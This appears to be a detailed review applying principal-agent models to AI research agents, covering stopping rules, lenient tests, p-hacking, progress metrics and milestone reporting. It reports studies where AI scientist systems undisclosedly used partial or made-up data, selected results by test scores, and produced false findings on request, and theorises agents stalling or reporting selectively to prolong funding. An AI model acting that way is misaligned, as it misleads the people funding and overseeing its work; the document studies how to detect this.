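1 - r(1 + Δ) / (2(1 + r) - Δ)

With a discount rate of r = 1 and Δ = 0.2, the expert shelves at 0.24 and launches at 0.68. By symmetry, the company would shelve at 0.32 and launch at 0.76 if it could do the research itself. These values of r and Δ are within the paper's range, since r must be at least 1 and, for this Δ, below 9.9. The condition that rules out splitting attention also holds (0.385 against a required 0.333).

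From the company's point of view, the expert therefore searches for too long as the case for shelving builds, and stops too soon as the case for launching builds. The company's right to stop him helps only with the first problem, because the company can't force him to keep learning.

When the company cannot stop the expert, he consults source A if p is below 0.438 and source B if it is above. At p = 0.42, he slightly prefers source A, which is worth 0.377 to him, compared with 0.374 for source B. But if the company can stop him, it will shelve the method as soon as p falls to 0.32, which leaves less time for a proof of success to turn up. This lowers the value of source A to 0.349, so he consults source B instead. The belief p then rises as long as source B reveals nothing, and the company has no reason to stop him.

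The table compares the two arrangements at different starting beliefs, calculated from the paper's equations.

| Probability that the method works | Expert has full control | Company's payoff | Company can stop him | Company's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | Consults A until 0.24 | 0.555 | Company shelves at once | 0.600 |
| 0.35 | Consults A until 0.24 | 0.474 | Consults A until 0.32 | 0.509 |
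| 0.42 | Consults A until 0.24 | 0.409 | Consults B until 0.68 | 0.385 |
| 0.50 | Consults B until 0.68 | 0.360 | Consults B until 0.68 | 0.360 |

At 0.42, the company loses about 6% of its payoff by keeping the right to stop the search. The search also takes longer, lasting 0.85 units of time on average when the company can stop the expert, compared with 0.73 when he has full control. One unit is the average wait for a proof from a source that can produce one.

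The harm occurs only between about 0.405 and 0.438. Below 0.405, the company would rather shelve the method at once than let the expert consult source B, so he returns to source A and the company's right to stop him helps again. The harm also depends on the two sides being close. With r = 1, it disappears once Δ reaches about 0.24. Beyond that point, where the expert would switch sources on his own, the company would rather shelve the method than let him consult source B, so the threat of shelving no longer pushes him to source B.

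Giving up the right to stop helps the principal only at some starting beliefs. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova point out that a principal who knows her starting belief can choose the better arrangement for it. In this example, she would keep the right at 0.35 and give it up at 0.42. They also note that an expert who pays a running cost for his research has less reason to prolong it, so the principal gains less from being able to stop him. A research agent usually spends the principal's money, so it lacks this restraint unless the principal builds it in.

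### When disagreement makes an agent learn more

*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) shows that a principal can be better off with an agent who disagrees with her somewhat than with one who agrees as closely as possible. The agent wants the right decision as much as she does, but only he has to do the work of learning, so he may learn too little.

In a simple version of their model, the right decision is worth 1 to both the principal and the agent, the wrong one is worth 0, and the agent can give up some of his payoff to learn the truth. Suppose he must give up 0.4, and both sides are 70% sure that one option is right. The agent expects 0.7 if he picks that option without checking and 0.6 if he checks, so he doesn't check. An agent who thought the odds were even would expect 0.5 without checking and 0.6 with it, so he would check, and the principal would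 get 1 for certain instead of an expected 0.7.

In the full model, the agent can choose any kind of evidence and pays in proportion to how much it reduces his uncertainty. An agent who starts with a strong opinion buys less evidence overall and concentrates on being right in the case he thinks more likely. If the principal's probability for one state is μ_p, her best agent has the probability

μ* = √μ_p / (√μ_p + √(1 - μ_p))

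For a principal at 0.7, this is about 0.60, so she wants someone who leans the same way but less strongly. The formula doesn't depend on how many resources learning takes.

The gain can be modest. With the paper's cost parameter set to 0.5, an agent who shares the principal's 0.7 probability for the likelier state chooses correctly 96% of the time when that state is true and 70% of the time when it isn't. For the agent who assigns it 0.60, the figures are 93% and 81%. Using the principal's probability, the overall chance of a correct decision rises from 88.1% to 89.2%.

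Too much disagreement leaves the principal worse off. Ilinov and colleagues find that an agent who puts the probability at around 0.15 to 0.25 still gathers evidence, but the same principal would do better to decide without him. They also show that a suitable difference in preferences can have the same effect as a difference in beliefs, so the benefit doesn't require the agent to be mistaken.

The worker in *Job Insecurity* avoids evidence because he could lose his job over it, whereas this agent gathers evidence because it helps him make a decision he cares about. Disagreement with the principal is therefore a poor guide to how fast an agent will learn, and what the agent stands to lose from the answer matters more. If a research agent has nothing to lose from the answer, a company that already favors its own idea may do well to use an agent that is less convinced of it.

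### How informative AI agents' experiments are

None of the available studies isolates deliberate slowing by AI research agents. Several benchmarks measure how well agents choose experiments, but none varies what an agent gains by keeping the question open. Their results show how informative the chosen experiments are, and sometimes why, but not whether an agent would choose less informative ones to prolong its work.

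Even the word "worse" needs care. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), a review, defines the lowest expected cost of settling a question by the formula

V(H) = min over e of [c(e) + Σ P(o | e, H)·V(H after e and o)]

Here H is the set of hypotheses still in play, e is an experiment with cost c(e), and o is a possible result. The best experiment has the lowest total of its own cost and the expected cost of the work remaining after it. The review adds that a realistic choice should also account for time, scarce samples, equipment use, safety and the risk of failure.

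An honest agent can therefore have good reasons to choose a less informative test. In the opening illustration, the narrow sample takes four times as long to expose a bad method. If it costs less than a quarter as much per day, its total cost is lower, and a company that isn't in a hurry should prefer it. To show that an agent is slowing the work, a company would have to compare the agent's whole plan with the best plan at the same prices. Nobody can calculate the best plan for most real research, and according to the review, practical systems have to use approximations.

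An agent can also delay the verdict by chasing good results. In *MECHVAR*, Yifan Guo (2026; not the Guo of the cutoff rule) tested ways of choosing experiments on a program that recognises handwritten digits. Guo planted two misleading shortcuts in the data and set up six possible explanations of the program's performance, which differed in how much the program relied on the digits and on each shortcut. The experimenter could run up to four of seven tests, such as removing a shortcut or scrambling the image.

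One selection rule always chose the test with the highest expected accuracy score. It identified the true explanation after one test 62% of the time. A second rule, which chose the test on which the explanations disagreed most, did so 89% of the time, and it was always right after two tests. Both rules used the same starting beliefs and predictions. Over the whole range of budgets, choosing tests by expected score did worse than choosing them at random (0.78 against about 0.87 on Guo's summary measure, where 1 is best).

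These were fixed formulas, not AI agents, and the list of explanations was complete from the start. But the result suggests that a company that tells its agent to keep scores high may get uninformative tests even if the agent isn't trying to prolong the project. A test that should go well under every explanation does little to show which one is right.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller (2026) tested actual AI agents on a similar problem. The agent must find out which of 20 known mechanisms drives a simulated chemical reaction. In each of up to five rounds, it chooses the starting amounts of three substances. The simulator then returns noisy measurements and a score for how well each mechanism fits all the data so far. The benchmark has 200 such reactions, and the researchers tested ten language models on it.

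Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best. It identified the mechanism more often than both a fixed plan that spread the experiments evenly and a standard statistical method that chose each experiment based on earlier results. It did worse than a program that simulated all 20 mechanisms before each round and picked the experiment with the highest expected information gain, meaning the largest average reduction in uncertainty. The program could run simulations while choosing experiments and the model couldn't, so the gap doesn't show that the model was underperforming on purpose.

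The researchers also had two language models grade 1,200 samples of the agents' written reasoning. The weaker agents were often good at working out which mechanisms were still plausible and how they differed. They were less reliable at designing an experiment to distinguish those mechanisms, or at predicting what each would produce. Chemists who checked 60 of the samples supported the grades for prediction, but supported those for experiment design less consistently.

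According to Kuroki and colleagues, an agent that understands the question, names the right rival explanations and then proposes a test that barely separates them may just be weak. This makes deliberate slowing harder to catch by reading an agent's reasoning, because a stalling agent would look the same.

Two other benchmarks compare agents' choices with random ones. *BoxingGym* (2025) compares the expected information gain of the agent's experiment with that of the best of 100 random experiments. It also found that models often did better after ten experiments if they had received no background information about the problem. Sometimes the background led a model to a strong assumption, for example that a signal faded symmetrically around a point, and the model kept that assumption after further experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) has agents investigate simulated worlds by choosing where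 to place particles, and compares their choices with random placement. Claude Opus 4.7 used its experiments better than GPT-5.5 and learned more from new data.

A benchmark of this kind could be adapted to detect deliberate stalling. The reaction task would suit this because the possible mechanisms are known and a program can estimate how informative each experiment is. Researchers could tell some agents that the run will end, and that they will stop earning reward, once the mechanism is clear. They could tell the others that the reward is the same no matter when they finish. A weak agent would choose uninformative experiments in both groups, while a stalling agent would do so only in the first. All the experiments would need to cost the same, so that saving money couldn't explain a difference between the groups.

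Poor tests can also end a line of work too early, as they did for the detector agent that Kirgis and colleagues observed.

The set-up closest to the one in this section is Albert, a system from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes how one language model plays several roles in Albert. A Theorist proposes hypotheses and experiments, a Director chooses what to test next, and a Technician carries out the experiment. The Director can end the search when it judges the theory complete. Otherwise the run ends after 24 hours and the Director submits its best theory so far.

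Albert explores five virtual worlds with about five invented laws each, so it can't succeed by remembering real science. In the chemistry world, GPT-5.5 found all five laws and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three laws in the ecology, physics or genetics world. Rowstron and Chadha also divide the score by the running time as a rough measure of how quickly each model makes progress.

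In a second task, the length of the search varied widely for reasons unrelated to funding. Albert has to design a material by setting 40 parameters, and every experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. When the models could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 averaged about 159 experiments per attempt and GPT-5.4 about 35. Gemini also found the best materials on average, and the logs show it building large optimisation programs that needed a lot of data. GPT-5.4 made small changes to its best result and stopped sooner. Both models faced the same penalty for extra experiments, so neither gained anything from running them for their own sake. A funder who looked only at the experiment counts might still suspect Gemini of dragging out the work.

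The main scores are weak evidence of whether Albert's Director stops at the right time. Each model makes three attempts in each world and only the best one counts, so an attempt that ended too early or ran too long may not affect the result. False laws don't lower the score either, so a Director that stops early and pads its theory with guesses loses no points for them. A funder, however, pays for all three attempts and has to act on the false laws as well as the true ones.

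## Choosing hypotheses and tests that favour one answer

An agent can delay the answer by choosing a slow test, but it can also change the answer by choosing which tests to run and report. It can do this without telling the company anything false, either by picking a test that bad projects often pass or by running many tests and reporting only the one that came out well.

### A lenient test

The standard example comes from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), in which a prosecutor decides how to investigate a defendant, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. To apply the same numbers to the streaming company, suppose its agent has a recommendation method with a 30% chance of being good. The company will launch the method if that chance reaches 50%, and the agent wants a launch whether or not the method is good.

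With a perfect test, the company would launch 30% of the time. The agent instead picks a test that good methods always pass and bad methods pass three times in seven. Out of 100 methods, all 30 good ones pass, and so do 30 of the 70 bad ones. Half of the methods that pass are good, which is just enough for the company to launch. The company therefore launches 60% of the time, even though it knows exactly how lenient the test is and updates its beliefs correctly.

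This test doesn't make the company's decisions correct more often. If the company shelved every method without testing, it would be right 70 times in 100. With the test, it correctly launches 30 methods and correctly shelves 40, which is also 70 in 100.

This approach has a limit, because the company's belief after the test, averaged over the possible results, must equal its belief before. If a pass has to raise the belief from 0.3 to 0.5, at most 0.3/0.5, or 60%, of methods can pass. If the company launched only when its belief reached 0.9, at most a third of methods could pass, and the agent's best test would pass only one in 21 bad methods. But the company would have to commit to that standard, because a method with a 60% chance of being good would still look worth launching.

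In this example, the company knows the design of the test and sees the result. These two protections prevent the agent from getting a launch when the evidence puts the chance that the method is good below 50%. If the company believed that bad methods passed only one time in ten, it would be 81% sure that any method that passed was good. An agent that could convince the company of this would use a test that every method passes.

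A company can also add its own tests. Su, Subramanian and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Trials*, study an agent that designs a first test, whose result determines which of two fixed tests comes next. They prove that if one of the two follow-ups is uninformative, the agent does as well as it would with no follow-up. It designs the first test to send doubtful methods to the uninformative follow-up, and to send the other follow-up only methods whose quality the first test has already revealed. So a company gets no extra protection if it rechecks methods after only one of the first test's two possible results.

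Checking every method helps. Suppose the company's own check passes 90% of good methods and 30% of bad ones. By my calculation, the agent can then get a launch 49% of the time instead of 60%, and the company is right 76% of the time instead of 70%. But the company would also be right 76% of the time using its own check alone, so the agent's test still doesn't make its decisions more accurate.

### Twenty tries and one report

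Now suppose the agent runs its tests in private and chooses which results to show. It looks for an improvement in 20 different groups of viewers, using a test that a useless method passes 5% of the time. If the method helps none of the groups and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 - 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64

The agent can then report that the method passed a 5% test among, say, older viewers who watch crime series at weekends. This is true, but the agent chose the hypothesis after seeing which group passed.

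Suppose a good method passes the test 80% of the time in any group. If the company believes the agent ran only one test, a pass will raise its estimate of the chance that the method is good from 30% to 87%. But if the agent tried 20 groups and would have reported any pass, a good method was almost certain to pass at least once, and a bad one had a 64% chance of doing so. The pass should then raise the estimate only to 40%, and the company should shelve the method.

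A company can correct for repeated tries only if it knows how many there were. For 20 tries, it could require a result that a useless method produces only 0.25% of the time, which would bring the chance of at least one false pass back to just under 5%. The 64% figure assumes that the tests are independent. When tests reuse the same viewers, their results tend to rise and fall together, so 20 tries give the agent fewer than 20 separate chances.

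### When secrecy leads to better evidence

Being able to run experiments in secret can also hurt the agent, because a principal who knows the agent can do this becomes more sceptical. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, shows that the agent may then have to choose a more informative test to be believed.

In Lou's example, a professor wants a raise from a dean. Both start out thinking there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. The dean gives a small raise if that estimate reaches 40% and a big one if it reaches 80%. The small raise is worth 1 to the professor and the big one is worth 1.2.

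If the dean can see every experiment, the professor picks a test that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. After a pass, the dean believes there is exactly a 40% chance that the research is good, which is enough for the professor to get the small raise.

If the professor can experiment in secret, this no longer works. After passing the first test, he could run a second one that reveals for certain whether the research is good. He would present a good result and get the big raise, or hide a bad one and keep the small raise. The dean knows this, so when she sees only the first pass, she suspects that a second test went badly.

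The professor's best response is a stricter first test, which bad research passes only one time in 16. If the research passes, he gets the big raise at once and has no reason to keep testing. The table compares the two cases, with payoffs calculated from Lou's numbers. Lou gives the chance of a big raise as 40%, but the pass rates in the example imply 25%.

| | Dean sees every experiment | Professor can experiment in secret |
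| --- | --- | --- |
| How often bad research passes | 3 in 8 | 1 in 16 |
| Chance of a pass | 50% | 25% |
| Dean's belief after a pass | 40% | 80% |
| Raise after a pass | Small | Big |
| Professor's expected payoff | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Secrecy makes the professor worse off and gives the dean better evidence. Under Lou's condition, when there are only two possible truths, the dean can trust a result that leaves some doubt only if it already earns the professor at least as much as certainty would. The small raise fails this condition, because proof of good research would earn him more.

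In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the condition holds from the start. A pass already gets the method launched, and conclusive proof could achieve no more, so being able to run secret tests changes nothing. The streaming company could change this by offering a small pilot at 50% confidence and a full launch at 90%. An agent that valued the full launch at less than 1.8 times the pilot would then choose the lenient test if the company could see everything. If the agent could run further tests in secret, it would have to use the strict test, which bad methods pass one time in 21.

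This conclusion assumes that the professor can't invent results and must show them in order from the first, although he can stop at any point. An agent that passed on its 20th try would have to show the 19 earlier results too, so Lou's model rules out reporting only the try that passed, which is the trick behind the 64%. A research agent that can choose which result files to send isn't bound by this rule. Lou's paper is also a draft, marked preliminary and incomplete, and it omits several proofs.

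### Repeating a study or adjusting its analysis

P-hacking is making a result look more statistically significant than it should. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers commonly count values of 5% or less as significant.

Cai, Pernoud and Xu (2026), in *Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?*, model two forms of p-hacking. In fast p-hacking, a researcher discards a disappointing result and repeats the study with new data. In slow p-hacking, the researcher makes small changes to the analysis, such as dropping outliers, until the result becomes significant. Both take effort, and the researcher gains only if a journal publishes the paper. In the model, journals publish all significant results but only some of the others. This selection alone makes the average published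 effect too large, and they ask whether p-hacking makes it larger still.

They find that fast p-hacking always increases the bias, though the extra bias shrinks toward zero as journals approach publishing only significant results, because readers would not have seen the failed studies anyway. Slow p-hacking increases the bias if journals are only mildly selective, but reduces it if they are very selective. The reduction occurs because researchers who adjust an analysis usually stop once the result is significant, so their results are the smallest significant ones and lower the published average.

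A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the true effect is 1 standard error and journals publish only estimates of at least 1.96 standard errors. The average published estimate is then 2.49. If researchers push every estimate between 1.5 and 1.96 up to 1.96, the average falls to 2.25, which is closer to the truth. But when there is no effect, the same adjustments raise the share of studies that journals publish from 2.5% to 6.7%.

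The second change matters more to a company deciding whether to launch a single method. Cai and colleagues study the average size of published effects and note that their results don't cover the harm from extra false positives. Lower average bias is therefore no reason for a principal to tolerate adjusted results.

They also applied a version of the model to two collections of published studies. In research on behavioural nudges, p-hacking may have reduced the bias from selective publication by as much as 54%. In research on development aid and economic growth, it appears to have increased the bias by 27%. They call this evidence suggestive, and both estimates depend on assumptions about how true effects vary between studies.

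The model's most useful result for a principal deciding what to forbid is that stopping fast p-hacking never increases the bias, but stopping only slow p-hacking can increase it if selection is strong. A company that hears only about successes is selecting as strongly as possible, and a research agent may be able to repeat an experiment far more easily than a human team can.

### Four tests of AI scientist systems

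In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) investigated whether AI systems choose tests and results that make their own work look better. They studied Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that use language models to take research from an idea to a finished paper.

The researchers invented a task so that the systems couldn't rely on remembered answers. Each item is a row of coloured shapes that a hidden rule accepts or rejects. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The system has to develop a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

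The examples came in three sets, as is usual in machine learning. A program learns from the training set, and researchers compare versions of it on the validation set. They should use the test set only once, at the end, because choosing a version by its test score makes that score too optimistic.

#### Choosing benchmarks

In the first experiment, Luo and colleagues asked each system to choose four of 20 benchmarks, or standard sets of examples. They had made each benchmark slightly harder than the one before, then hidden the order by giving the benchmarks random five-letter names and shuffling the list for every run. The systems could see the best previous score on each benchmark, which was higher on the easier ones. A second version of the experiment left out those scores.

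Agent Laboratory usually picked the first four benchmarks on the list. It made an explicit choice in 945 of 1,000 runs, and picked the first four in 82.4% of those. Without the previous scores, it picked them in 79.6% of 927 runs. A random choice would produce the first four about once in 5,000 runs.

The AI Scientist v2 named its benchmarks in only about a third of its 1,000 research proposals. When it could see the previous scores, it strongly favoured easy benchmarks.

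| Difficulty | Share of choices with previous scores shown | Share without them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 47.1% | 18.0% |
| Moderate | 16.4% | 17.9% |
| Standard | 11.5% | 22.6% |
| Hard | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Extreme | 15.9% | 23.3% |

An easy benchmark resembles the lenient test in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, since even a poor method can score well on it. But a high previous score is harder to beat, so preferring easy benchmarks doesn't necessarily make a new method look like an improvement. Luo and colleagues conclude that the systems didn't seek out benchmarks on which their own methods did well. However, both systems chose benchmarks before running any experiments, so they had no results of their own to guide them.

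#### Looking at the test data

Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled some examples to find out whether the systems used the test set too early. Even a program that had learned the rule perfectly should score only about 80% with 20% of the test labels wrong, and about 70% with 30% wrong. A much higher score would suggest that the system had seen the test labels. Half of the runs had wrong labels in all three sets, and half only in the validation and test sets.

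Neither The AI Scientist v2 nor Agent Laboratory peeked at the test labels in its 20 runs. However, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset in five runs, and it reported test scores of 100% in three of those and 97.48% in a fourth. Agent Laboratory used only part of the data in one run, where it scored 71% against a limit of 70%, and made up a dataset in another.

Agent Laboratory didn't disclose these changes in its papers, and The AI Scientist v2 sometimes didn't either. Luo and colleagues suggest that the systems favour quick routes to high scores. In its logs, Agent Laboratory gave faster training or prototyping as the reason. A reader who doesn't know which data a system used can't tell what a score of 100% means. The company then loses its first protection, knowing the design of the test, even though nobody meant to deceive it.

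#### Choosing a measure

The third experiment gave the systems two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to items with many different shapes, and the other to items with many different colours. Luo and colleagues could make either measure give a worse score by mislabelling 30% of the test items with the most shapes or the most colours. They also varied which measure the instructions mentioned first, and ran each combination ten times. The table shows which measures the systems reported.

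| Measure mentioned first | Measure made to look worse | Agent Laboratory | The AI Scientist v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape | Shape | Shape only in 10 runs | Both in 5, shape only in 2, neither in 3 |
| Shape | Colour | Shape only in 10 runs | Both in 4, neither in 6 |
| Colour | Shape | Both in 10 runs | Both in 6, neither in 4 |
| Colour | Colour | Both in 7, shape only in 3 | Both in 7, neither in 3 |

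Luo and colleagues found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose flattering measures. When the instructions mentioned the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure, even when it looked worse. Only the three runs in the last row, in which Agent Laboratory dropped the less favourable measure, might suggest selective reporting, and three runs are too few to show a pattern.

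The AI Scientist v2 ignored both measures in 16 of its 40 runs and reported something else, such as its training loss or a measure it had devised. Luo and colleagues treat this as a failure to follow the design. The experiment doesn't show whether the substitutes made the results look better.

#### Selecting results by their test scores

The fourth experiment produced the clearest evidence of bias. Both systems generate several candidate experiments and use an automatic scoring step to decide which to develop or report. Luo and colleagues gave this step five candidates at a time, ranked from best to worst on the training and validation sets. The test scores followed the same ranking in the unaltered groups, but the researchers reversed them in the altered groups, so the candidate ranked best on those sets had the worst test score. They used 20 research projects and repeated each selection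 ten times.

| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, unaltered | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist v2, unaltered | The AI Scientist v2, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

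Reversing the test scores changed which candidates the systems chose, so the scoring step was taking those scores into account. The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate before the reversal, but chose it almost half the time afterwards. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction, though less strongly.

Some of the shift could be reasonable caution. A method that does well in validation but badly on the test set might have a flaw, so a careful researcher might also avoid it. But caution doesn't explain why The AI Scientist v2 so often preferred the candidate that had done worst in both training and validation.

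This selection can happen without any intent to deceive. The scoring step had access to the test scores and favoured candidates that did well on them. For a reader, the result is the same as if a person had tried several methods on the test set and published the winner. Developers could remove this bias by withholding the test scores until the system has chosen. In a separate experiment, Luo and colleagues found that an automated reviewer caught such faults more often when it had the logs and code than when it had only the paper.

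Their experiment doesn't measure how much this inflates a reported score, and the effect may be small. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measures the inflation for programs that build machine-learning models automatically and choose among them by test score. The inflation grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy. Because all the candidates were scored on the same test examples, much of the luck was shared and gave none an advantage.

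Small differences can still decide a close comparison. Orcetra, one of these programs, won 59.4% of its comparisons under the original rules, but only 34.3% once the researchers selected models on separate data, enforced the time limit and gave every program the same computing power. Selecting models on separate data accounted for 4.8 points of the drop, and equalising computing power accounted for most of the rest.

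Luo and colleagues tested only two systems, which ran on models that have since been replaced, so their results don't show how often current research agents make the same mistakes.

### Asking newer agents for a finding

*Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) tested four leading AI agents for selective analysis. The researchers gave the agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling, defensible finding. An analysis chosen in advance would give a significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one between 54% and 98% of the time. The rate was 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol.

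The simulated study was a trial of an employment support programme with 2,000 participants. The data covered nine outcomes, including earnings, debt and health, each measured after six and twelve months. The agents could choose the outcome, the measurement date, the group of people and the details of the analysis.

These choices alone can produce such high rates without any false statement. If the 18 outcome measurements were independent, testing all of them would give at least one significant result 60% of the time. About 41 independent tests would give an 88% rate, and an agent that also tries different groups of people can easily run that many.

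Gunsilius and colleagues also measure how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the results it sees. They run the agent's finished analysis on many random subsamples of the data and sort the subsamples into two groups: those where the result looks at least as strong as the original, and those where it looks weaker. They then start a fresh copy of the agent on subsamples from both groups, with the same instructions, and record how often it chooses the same analysis. An agent that ignored the results would choose it equally often in both groups.

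The correction multiplies the reported p-value by the rate at which the agent chooses the analysis on favourable subsamples, divided by the rate at which it chooses that analysis overall. For example, the researchers simulated a selector that picks the test with the smallest p-value out of six independent tests 80% of the time, and one of the six at random otherwise. Their formula corrects a p-value of 5% from this selector to about 22%, a multiplier of about 4.4. In simulations where the true effects were zero, the correction brought the rate of false findings back to near 5%.

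The agents behaved inconsistently on real data. On data from a well-known minimum-wage study, GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to limit its search, but it returned to its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant.

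An agent's assurance that it hasn't searched for a good result is therefore weak evidence. Some of the agents also tried to correct for having run several tests, but this didn't solve the problem, because the correction depends on the list of tests, which the agents had chosen after looking at the data.

The replay method depends on the agent describing its analysis accurately. The undisclosed datasets in Luo and colleagues' experiments would violate this requirement. The method also works poorly if the agent rarely makes the same choice twice, as may happen with an instruction as open as "find me something interesting". And it assumes that the person giving the instructions doesn't revise them after seeing results.

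The rates were probably high partly because the prompt asked the agents for a compelling finding. This fits the earlier evidence that instructions can give agents a motive.

An instruction can also change an agent's conclusion while barely affecting its estimates. In an experiment described in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers told agents to choose, among defensible analyses, the result closest to a hypothesis that predicted a negative effect. Across 20 runs of Anthropic's Claude Code, the share of estimates that were significantly negative rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, but the agent's overall verdict on the hypothesis reversed.

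OpenAI's Codex changed its verdict much less, from 3 supporting runs out of 20 to 5. But in 5 runs, compared with 1 before, it used a rule that counted either of two results as support. Such a rule gives the hypothesis a second chance to pass without lowering the standard for either test. A company that reads only the verdict wouldn't notice the extra chance, but it could if the agent also reported the rule and both results.

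## Deciding what counts as progress

In the examples so far, the streaming company has decided what counts as success. A long project may not succeed for months, so funders often ask for signs of progress in the meantime. A progress metric is the number or event that the agent reports to show the work is advancing. An agent that chooses this metric can keep a hopeless project funded without saying anything false or hiding any result.

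In a simplified example with invented numbers, the company cancels a project after 11 days without reported progress, the limit it preferred earlier for an idea with an even chance of being good. If only a success counts as progress, a bad idea loses its funding on day 11.

Now suppose the agent may also count events that occur just as often whether the idea is good or bad, such as cleaning a dataset or speeding up the training code. Each report restarts the clock. If these events occur at random at a rate of λ a day, and the clock runs for g days, a bad idea keeps its funding for an average of

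(e^(λg) - 1)/λ days

Here g is exactly 10·ln 3, or about 10.99 days. The chance of g days passing without an event is e^(-λg), so the agent reports an average of e^(λg) - 1 events before the first gap that long. Dividing by the daily rate λ converts this to days.

| Reportable events per day | Average number reported before funding ends | Average days of funding for a bad idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
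| 0 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 40 |
| 0.3 | 26 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 242 | 484 |

At 0.3 events a day, the agent has something to report about twice a week. The bad idea then costs the company 1 a day, for a total of 87, although a success would be worth only 40.

The company could shorten the time limit. At 0.3 events a day, a limit of 6.5 days would bring the average back down to 20. But the agent could respond by dividing its work into smaller steps and reporting each one.

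Guo's moving deadline doesn't have this weakness, because an event that is equally likely whether the idea is good or bad is no evidence, so it wouldn't move the deadline. But to apply her rule, the company has to know how likely each event is in both cases, and the agent may be the only one who knows that.

### Reporting completion but not stagnation

A milestone is an intermediate stage that must be completed before the project can succeed, so reaching one is real evidence of progress, unlike cleaning a dataset. *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (Senkov, 2022) studies an agent that can't invent milestones but can decide when to report them.

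His example is a startup that needs an investor's money to build a quantum computer. The project has two stages, a prototype and a finished product, and each stage takes a random amount of time, with completions arriving at rate λ. The investor pays c a day and receives v if the product is finished by a final date T. The startup benefits from the funding itself, so it wants it to last as long as possible. At the start, neither side knows how the work will go. The startup commits to a reporting policy. The investor sees only what that policy reveals and can permanently stop funding the project at any time.

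For an illustration, let λ be 0.1 a day and T be 30 days. On the first day, the chance that both stages will be finished by day 30 is 80%. If the investor hears nothing, he should still say 80% on day 20, because silence that he expected in any case tells him nothing. But that figure is an average over three very different situations:

| Situation on day 20 | Chance of being in it | Chance of completion by day 30 |
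| --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages finished | 59% | 100% |
| Only the milestone reached | 27% | 63% |
| No milestone yet | 14% | 26% |

An investor who valued the finished product at 25 and faced a daily cost of 1 would want to give up on day 19 if he knew there was no milestone, so the startup would rather he didn't know.

Senkov finds that the startup's best reporting policy depends on how attractive the project is, measured by the cost-benefit ratio κ = c/(vλ). The table gives the ranges for this illustration, calculated from his equations with a daily cost of 1.

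| Value of the finished project | What the agent promises to report |
| --- | --- |
| Above 66.9 | Nothing, because the principal will pay for all 30 days anyway |
| 21.9 to 66.9 | Completion only, usually with a delay |
| 20.5 to 21.9 | Completion at once, plus whether it has reached the milestone by an interim deadline |
| Below 20.5 | Nothing, because the principal wouldn't fund the project even if it could see everything |

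When the agent reports that the project is complete, the principal can collect the reward and stop paying. This good news doesn't end any project that might still succeed. News of a missed milestone helps the principal only by letting it abandon the project early, in which case the agent loses its remaining funding. The agent therefore offers good news first and adds bad news only when good news isn't enough to get the project started.

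Good news stops being enough at the boundary of 21.9, the project value at which the principal breaks even by funding the project until it is finished or day 30 arrives. Under that plan, the principal pays for 17.5 days on average and has an 80% chance of success, so the break-even value is 17.5 divided by 0.8, or about 21.9.

The streaming company's value of 40 falls well inside the range where the agent reports only completion. With no reports, the company would pay until day 21.5 and expect to gain 3.8. The agent can do better for itself by promising to say on day 27.7 whether the project is finished and, if it isn't, to report completion as soon as it happens. The company then keeps paying past day 21.5 because the promised report is close enough to be worth waiting for.

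This policy gives the company an expected gain of 3.8, the same as it would get without reports. If the company could see every stage, its expected gain would be 14.6, and funding would last 17.2 days on average instead of 28.2. The project has a 76% chance of being already finished when the first report arrives, so the company often keeps paying after the work is done. Senkov notes that an agent with more expertise than the principal can defend such a delay by saying it needs to recheck the data.

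For a weak project, the agent proposes a later interim deadline than the company would choose. If the finished project is worth 21, the company would like to stop on day 6 unless the agent has reached the milestone. The agent instead proposes day 13.5, the latest deadline the company would accept and still start the project, because with that deadline its expected gain is zero. The agent announces a fixed date because a random one with the same average would be worse for both sides.

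The same structure holds when the two sides share the profit or discount the future, but it depends on the agent being able to dictate the reporting terms. Senkov justifies this by pointing to the shortage of people who can build quantum computers, and he assumes that the investor can't send in an outside monitor.

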